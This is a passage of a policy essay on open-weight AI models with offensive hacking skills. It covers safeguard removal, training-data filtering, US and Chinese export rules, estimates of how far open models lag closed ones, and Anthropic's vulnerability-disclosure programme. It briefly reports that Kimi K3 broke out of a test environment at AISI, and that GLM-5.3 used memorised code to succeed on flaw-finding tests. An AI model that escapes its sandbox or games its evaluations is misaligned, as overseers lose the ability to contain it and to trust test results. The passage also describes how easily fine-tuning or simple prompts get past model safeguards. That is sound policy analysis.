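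Legal duties on companies also leave gaps. European rules can treat a business that modifies a model as its new provider, with a provider's obligations, but only if the change is significant. Gomes notes that removing safeguards can take too little computing to meet that threshold. The EU's revised product liability law may still apply to a company that sells a modified model that causes harm. A hobbyist who gives one away faces less legal risk, and a state-sponsored hacker in a country that won't extradite him faces almost none.

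### Removing the skill before release

A developer could also avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill, so that an attacker has nothing to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biological threats in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed material that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to select which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

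They then attacked the finished models by training them on biothreat text, using up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. This is a large improvement over refusal training, which ten examples can undo.

It is less impressive as a cost in computing. Engineers estimate the work of training at six operations per weight per token:

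6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could train the model on 300 million tokens of text, about 225 million words, in about nine hours. Larger models would take longer, but the attacker's main difficulty would be finding that much useful text on a subject where good material is scarce.

Anthropic tried filtering too, with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

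(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering training data seems much less suited to limiting cyber skills. A developer can remove papers on making biological viruses more infectious without making the model worse at French or accounting. But a model that understands how programs use memory also understands much of what it needs to exploit a memory error. Public software fixes show where the flaws were, so removing every hint about flaws would also remove examples that teach the model to write good code.

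The attacker also no longer lacks text, because exploit databases, conference talks and solutions to hacking contests are all online, many of them to train defenders. In the biology experiment, filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so an agent with a web browser could look up the techniques its developer had left out of the training data. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can't yet say reliably which training texts produce which abilities.

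A developer can more plausibly avoid training a model on exploit-writing exercises. The model would then have general programming ability but less practice at attacks. The developer could also train selected abilities into separate modules and hold those back at release. Tse and colleagues describe early work on this method. If it worked on a large scale, a company could publish the general model and keep the hacking module on its own computers for licensed users. So far researchers have demonstrated it only on small models.

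Chinese developers have started to reduce offensive cyber skills in commercial models. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had cut cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it that month, and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe the recent Chinese models as weaker at attack and better at defence, but give no test results. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though no method eliminates the risk. A convincing test would measure how much of the missing skill a hostile team with a realistic budget could restore to Hy4.

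### The American rule that exempted published weights

In 2024 the US government decided against restricting open weights for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded in July that the evidence neither justified limits nor ruled them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The models it considered were far weaker at hacking than those of 2026, so its conclusion is a poor guide to current risks. Its plan for monitoring risks is more useful today, but Zhang notes that officials never established a clear mechanism for moving from observation to restriction.

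In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its "AI diffusion" rule, which placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

For many countries, an American company would therefore have needed a licence to send such weights to a single customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because export rules generally don't cover published information, the best open models were then weaker than the best closed ones, and officials judged that the benefits of open release outweighed its risks.

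Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned hosted models, so it didn't replace the rule's treatment of weights or change the exemption for publishing them.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A law against publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge, and the closest precedents concern encryption and guns. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a military item. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint,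 a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

*Bernstein* is weaker as a precedent than people often suggest. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also limited their reasoning to source code that people can read.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more lasting ruling in 2000, when another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government may therefore restrict code because of its function if the restriction serves an important interest and doesn't burden more speech than necessary.

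A lawsuit over gun plans shows how judges might treat files that can't be recalled once published. In 2013 a Texas company called Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to remove them. The company sued and asked to publish while the case continued, but an appeals court refused in 2016. The judges observed that files published during the case would stay online more or less forever even if the company lost, whereas waiting would only delay publication if it won. They didn't decide whether the files were protected speech.

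After a settlement and further lawsuits, the Commerce Department took over the rules for most files for 3D-printed guns. It now requires a licence to post certain ready-to-print files online, despite its general exemption for published information. Commerce could try to exclude weights from that exemption in a similar way.

None of these cases settles whether weights are speech. Nobody can learn an idea by reading 70 billion numbers, which makes weights look more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers study published weights to understand how models work, and a rule requiring approval before publication would resemble the scheme Bernstein challenged. A narrow rule for models proven capable of attacks would probably be more likely to survive in court than a limit based on size alone. Either rule would apply only to people whom American courts can reach.

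### The case for restricting releases

A ban could make dangerous models harder to obtain and use even if it didn't eliminate every copy, and people can favour restrictions on that basis. Lawful websites would stop offering the models, cloud services would stop running them, and engineers would stop publishing compressed versions with easy instructions. An attacker would have to find a copy on a file-sharing network, trust that nobody had tampered with it, and get it working without much help. These obstacles would deter some small-time extortionists but wouldn't stop an intelligence agency.

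The LLaMA leak is a reason not to expect too much from controls applied after weights are released. Meta asked websites to take down the leaked files, but the model continued to spread, and within weeks hobbyists had it running on laptops. However, no law made it a crime to have or improve the leaked model, and a real ban might have discouraged the people who made it easy to use.

The argument is stronger for models not yet published. Özcan and colleagues would permit a release only when its developer can show that the risks are manageable, because a mistaken release is permanent and may go unrecognised until it has caused harm. Safety tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out, as the researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to cover every weakness.

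In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson, who report this finding, explain that open-weight systems appeal to hackers because they can run them locally and change their settings. But Ding and Anderson don't say how much the model helped, or whether these hackers ran it themselves or used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have cut off their access. The finding is good evidence that attackers find the model useful, but weaker evidence that a ban on publishing weights would have stopped them.

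Much of the disagreement turns on marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds to what people can already do. If ten free models can write the same exploit, an eleventh changes little. Applied to one release at a time, though, this test can approve a long series of small steps. Suppose each release raises attackers' ability by 5% over the one before, and regulators consider 5% acceptable. After ten releases the total increase is 63%:

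1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each new model. They also want lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because a host can catch some misuse after release.

### The case against restricting them

Opponents of a ban on open weights fear that it would leave a few companies and two governments in control of advanced AI. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download one and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without open weights they would depend on foreign hosts, and in June 2026 a letter from Washington was enough to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

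Restrictions could also hurt defenders more than attackers. With open weights, agencies such as CERT-In and independent researchers who can't get into OpenAI's top tier can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. A ban would take that option away from everyone who obeys the law, while criminals would keep their copies with the safeguards removed.

Gomes also predicts that people who lose legal access will move to unmonitored channels. His evidence is chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts weights. For example, we can't infer much about how many criminals would obtain a banned hacking model from office workers using a banned chatbot to summarise meetings.

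The harder problem for supporters of an American ban is that other countries publish weights too, and many of the leading open models come from China. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights while Moonshot and Z.AI continued, attackers and everyone else who wanted open weights would download the Chinese models. American developers would lose influence, and the danger would not fall much. This objection is weaker if China also limits what its companies release, and in October 2026 the Chinese government took a step that looked like such a limit.

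### China's draft export ban

China divides its catalogue of sensitive technologies into two lists, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list, and may export those on the much longer restricted list only under certain conditions. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

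China's draft export catalogue would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence to export AI technology for finding software flaws, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026). Officials fear that the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 make a similar distinction between malware, which they ban, and security work that also helps defenders. It is unclear whether exporting a general-purpose model that can both write malicious code and find software flaws would be prohibited or need a licence.

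The draft also covers the weights and core technology of leading language models, but published accounts disagree about which ones. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model qualifies if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the developer must also have trained the model on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. A model like Kimi K3 might therefore need a licence under one account but not the other.

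The ministry's proposal would still allow open-weight releases. It would grant automatic licences for open-source releases and exclude technology that is already public. During the consultation, companies had to register covered exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases by 22 October, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. ChinaTalk suggests that the draft might even encourage companies to publish large models before the final rules take effect. Public comments were due by 15 November, as The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reported.

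The draft treats hosting very differently from Washington's June order. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website without an export licence, because the technology would stay in China. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a company that used its own overseas cloud might get an automatic licence. Beijing would control the transfer of weights and leave decisions about foreign users to the host.

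Companies may be going further than the draft requires. Ding and Anderson report that Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have reduced cyber functions, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. They plausibly attribute these changes to official pressure. Moonshot also had its own reason, since the earlier Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Alibaba can also charge for access to a model that nobody else can run.

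Alibaba can decide who uses the full version of its new flagship model and can close users' accounts. It can't do either with the older Qwen models, which are among the most downloaded in the world.

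## How much time restricted access gives defenders

A restricted tier keeps a hacking ability away from unapproved users only until somebody publishes weights with the same ability. Before that happens, approved defenders can find and repair flaws while most attackers have weaker tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as a window of time before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. How much the window helps depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

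### How researchers measure the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

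Edwards and Emberson used a generous test for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its main score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The four-month estimate may also be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models for. The index also omits models with too few public results, which could easily include a model in a restricted tier.

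In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these tests as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. From these results, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

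DeepSeek's model did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag there was therefore longer than AISI's range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it tested models on only a few networks, none with active defenders. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

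The biggest limit on AISI's estimate is that it compares open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

Newer figures are in the upper part of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber skills. An earlier study, summarised on 4o4-ai, put that model's predecessor, GLM-5, at 5.7 months behind on offensive tasks.

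| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
| 4o4-ai | GLM-5 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

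Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. Distillation may shorten the lag in future, and China's draft export rules might lengthen it.

### Did GLM-5.2 replace the restricted models?

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the Commerce Department's directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and published the weights on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and cost about half as much to run. But the directive didn't cover Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

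Much of the excitement came from Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, tested models on one type of flaw, where a website shows a user someone else's records without checking permission. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, against 32% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Semgrep's full results, Claude Code scored 37% with one version of Opus and 28% with newer ones, so the 32% looks like an average.

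The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds):

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

A model would score 39% if it found 32% of the flaws and half of the flaws it reported were real. GLM-5.2 did this for about $0.17 per flaw found.

Semgrep tested neither Mythos nor Fable, despite the title. It ran one test on one dataset, which required the models to find flaws but not exploit them. Supporting software made a bigger difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary coding setup and 61% in Semgrep's system, which first lists the places in a program where the flaw could occur.

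Another security company, Graphistry, found a similar pattern. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of Graphistry's 59 challenges and tied some closed models, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's tools solved 35.

Broader tests suggest that GLM-5.2 was not a replacement for Mythos 5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI rated it below Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. A foreign defender who lost access to Mythos 5 in June could get useful help from GLM-5.2 with some code reviews, but the model was roughly as capable as the closed models of the previous winter.

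### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos Preview's lead

GLM-5.3, which followed in August, is a more serious rival. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports some of Anthropic's results. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40.

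If ExploitBench is the right comparison, Mythos Preview's lead lasted between four and five months, from April to August. That was shorter than Anthropic expected. On 2 June, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Other results suggest a longer lead. Lee and Barry estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of about January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to make the same progress in December 2025.

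Irregular also found a problem with tests that ask a model to find flaws in open-source code. GLM-5.3 had memorised some of the original code, and this helped in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a planted flaw without much skill at finding new ones. Closed models do this too, so it's hard to say whether open or closed models benefit more.

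Anthropic's figures are consistent with an open model catching up with one restricted model while remaining behind the next, though Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. A provider may therefore get little warning before its lead shrinks.

### Months of lead and repairs per month

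A simple model shows how much defenders can do with a lead:

**flaws left open = flaws found − (repairs per month × months of lead)**

The result can't fall below zero. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which provides rough values for the other terms. By 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, and it knew of 629 patches. The number of patches in late May was 97, according to The Hacker News (2026). That makes 532 repairs in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. With a four-month lead:

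5,087 − (100 × 4) = 4,687 flaws left open

The table varies both the lead and the repair rate:

| Repairs per month | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,687 | 4,387 | 4,087 |
| 400 | 3,487 | 2,287 | 1,087 |
| 1,000 | 1,087 | 0 | 0 |

The lead and the repair rate multiply, so doubling either has the same effect. In practice, the repair rate matters more because it can change more. AISI's estimates of the lag since 2025 range from four to ten months, a factor of 2.5. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month, so its rate rose 14-fold.

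Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, so a volunteer project couldn't expect the same increase. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for filtering out bad reports. A provider can influence repairs more than the lag, which depends largely on its competitors.

The model optimistically assumes that defenders know about every flaw from the start. A flaw reported in the third month of a four-month lead leaves its maintainer only a few weeks to fix it. The model also counts a repair as complete when the maintainer publishes it, although users still have to install it.

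The delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users has become dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to locate the flaws and wrote working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If repairs take a month to reach users, a four-month lead leaves only three useful months. At 400 repairs a month, losing that month would leave 3,887 flaws open instead of 3,487.

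Other simplifications make the model's estimate of risk too high. Some of the reported flaws are minor or not real, and attackers won't exploit every flaw as soon as they get a better AI model. The result is a rough measure of exposure and shouldn't be read as a forecast of break-ins.

### What Glasswing's figures count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has repeatedly compared Anthropic's claims with its public data. Anthropic keeps a ledger that lists a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the details against it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gives the counts from Garrity's November review, from which these percentages follow:

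| Count in November 2026 | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 100% |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% |
| Unique entries that VulnCheck counts as validated | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| Ledger entries marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

The 217 fixes are 4.1% of the 5,276 unique entries, which is a fairer comparison because nobody can expect maintainers to fix flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported. Anthropic had yet to report 193 of those entries. "Validated" may be too strong a word, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check and warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives.

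The dashboard's 629 patches are almost three times the ledger's 217. In September the figures were 421 and 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Over the next two months the dashboard added 208 patches and the ledger only 15, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't keep the ledger up to date. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had patched only 12.4% of the flaws reported to them.

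Glasswing participants' own unaudited count for April to July is far higher, at least 129,000 confirmed flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists flaws that the company found in open-source projects, most of which somebody else has to fix. The participants mainly scanned their own code, so their staff could confirm and repair flaws without telling an outside maintainer. They may also have applied different standards for what counts as a flaw. Dividing Anthropic's 217 fixes by the participants' 129,000 flaws would therefore not give a meaningful repair rate.

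Garrity's September review also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first. Another 18 findings had a patch before Anthropic reported them, so delays in reporting can use up some of the time that restricted access gives defenders.

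### The work passed to maintainers

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity ones. If checking a report takes two hours, the 45 reports would take 90 hours, more than two weeks of full-time work for one person.

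Stenberg's results look very different from Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were valid. Anthropic's figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers won't fix. One project can't establish the general error rate, but it shows why a maintainer might complain even when most reviewed findings are real.

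Anthropic had explained the backlog on 8 October, a month before Garrity's review, saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It said it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

Anthropic has responded by passing some of the checking to maintainers. Those who want every report can get them unreviewed, in bulk, and others can use its new scanner and sort the findings themselves. This gets information out faster, but the backlog may move from Anthropic's reviewers to volunteers. Anthropic has also created a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund provides Claude credits, which can help a project write and test patches but don't directly pay anyone to review them.

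In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog of candidates would take about 2.4 years at the then-current pace. Even the longest lag in the table above is less than a third of that.

### Which abilities belong in a restricted tier

Restriction makes most sense for abilities that still give the restricted model a clear lead and that help attackers more than defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, which suggests that the lead varies considerably by task:

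| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 |

These figures come from a developer with a product to promote, and CyberGym uses known flaws that a model may have memorised. If the figures are roughly right, keeping attackers from using a closed model to find flaws achieves little, because they can download a model with similar ability. The case is stronger for restricting a model's ability to build exploits and carry out long attacks by itself.

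Wider access to flaw-finding could still make the maintainers' problem worse, because in the lead-time model it adds findings without adding repairs. Access would do more good if the provider required users to confirm a flaw and, where possible, supply a patch before reporting it.

Providers can also share a restricted model's results without letting people prompt it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest patches. They receive a description of each flaw and a proposed fix, but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This reaches more defenders at lower risk, if Anthropic can tell whether customers own the code they scan. A description of a flaw in someone else's software would still help an attacker who could use another model to write the exploit.

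### When restrictions should end

The measured lags vary too much to set a reliable expiry date for the approval requirement. Regular reviews of each ability would work better, starting about four months after the restricted release, with the requirement removed when a downloadable model performs about as well. The reviewers should test that model with its refusals removed and with good supporting software, because attackers can do the same. AISI or CAISI would be a more credible judge than the provider, which might want to keep a product exclusive or release it early.

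A close result on one benchmark isn't enough reason to lift restrictions on a whole tier of models. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but far behind the leading American models. GLM-5.3's performance against Mythos Preview on ExploitBench might justify letting more users write exploits with that older model, but it is weak evidence about Mythos 5.

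A provider that stops requiring approval can keep its other controls, such as classifiers and account bans. It can also restore the requirement if dropping it turns out badly.

### What exclusion costs defenders

At the start of June, Anthropic had given Glasswing access to about 50 organisations and was adding roughly 150 more. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Taking 200,000 as the low end:

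200 ÷ 200,000 = 0.1%

This understates the benefit, because a repair by one software company protects all its customers who install it. But a hospital with badly configured servers and old internal programs can't get those problems fixed through a Glasswing member's update. Anthropic has since opened more ways to get access to Mythos, which reduces this disadvantage for organisations that can pass its checks or buy an Enterprise plan.

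Attackers are already using open tools. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government had used open-source AI agents. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of Irregular's attack tasks.

Defenders can download GLM-5.3 too. The security firm SRLabs got a small Qwen model on a Mac laptop to produce about as many findings as leading cloud models in reviews of two apps, though only with carefully designed supporting software. That count doesn't show how many findings were correct or serious. SRLabs also noted that the companies most in need of security reviews often go without the leading models. A small company without a security team would probably struggle to set up its own system and is unlikely to qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier.
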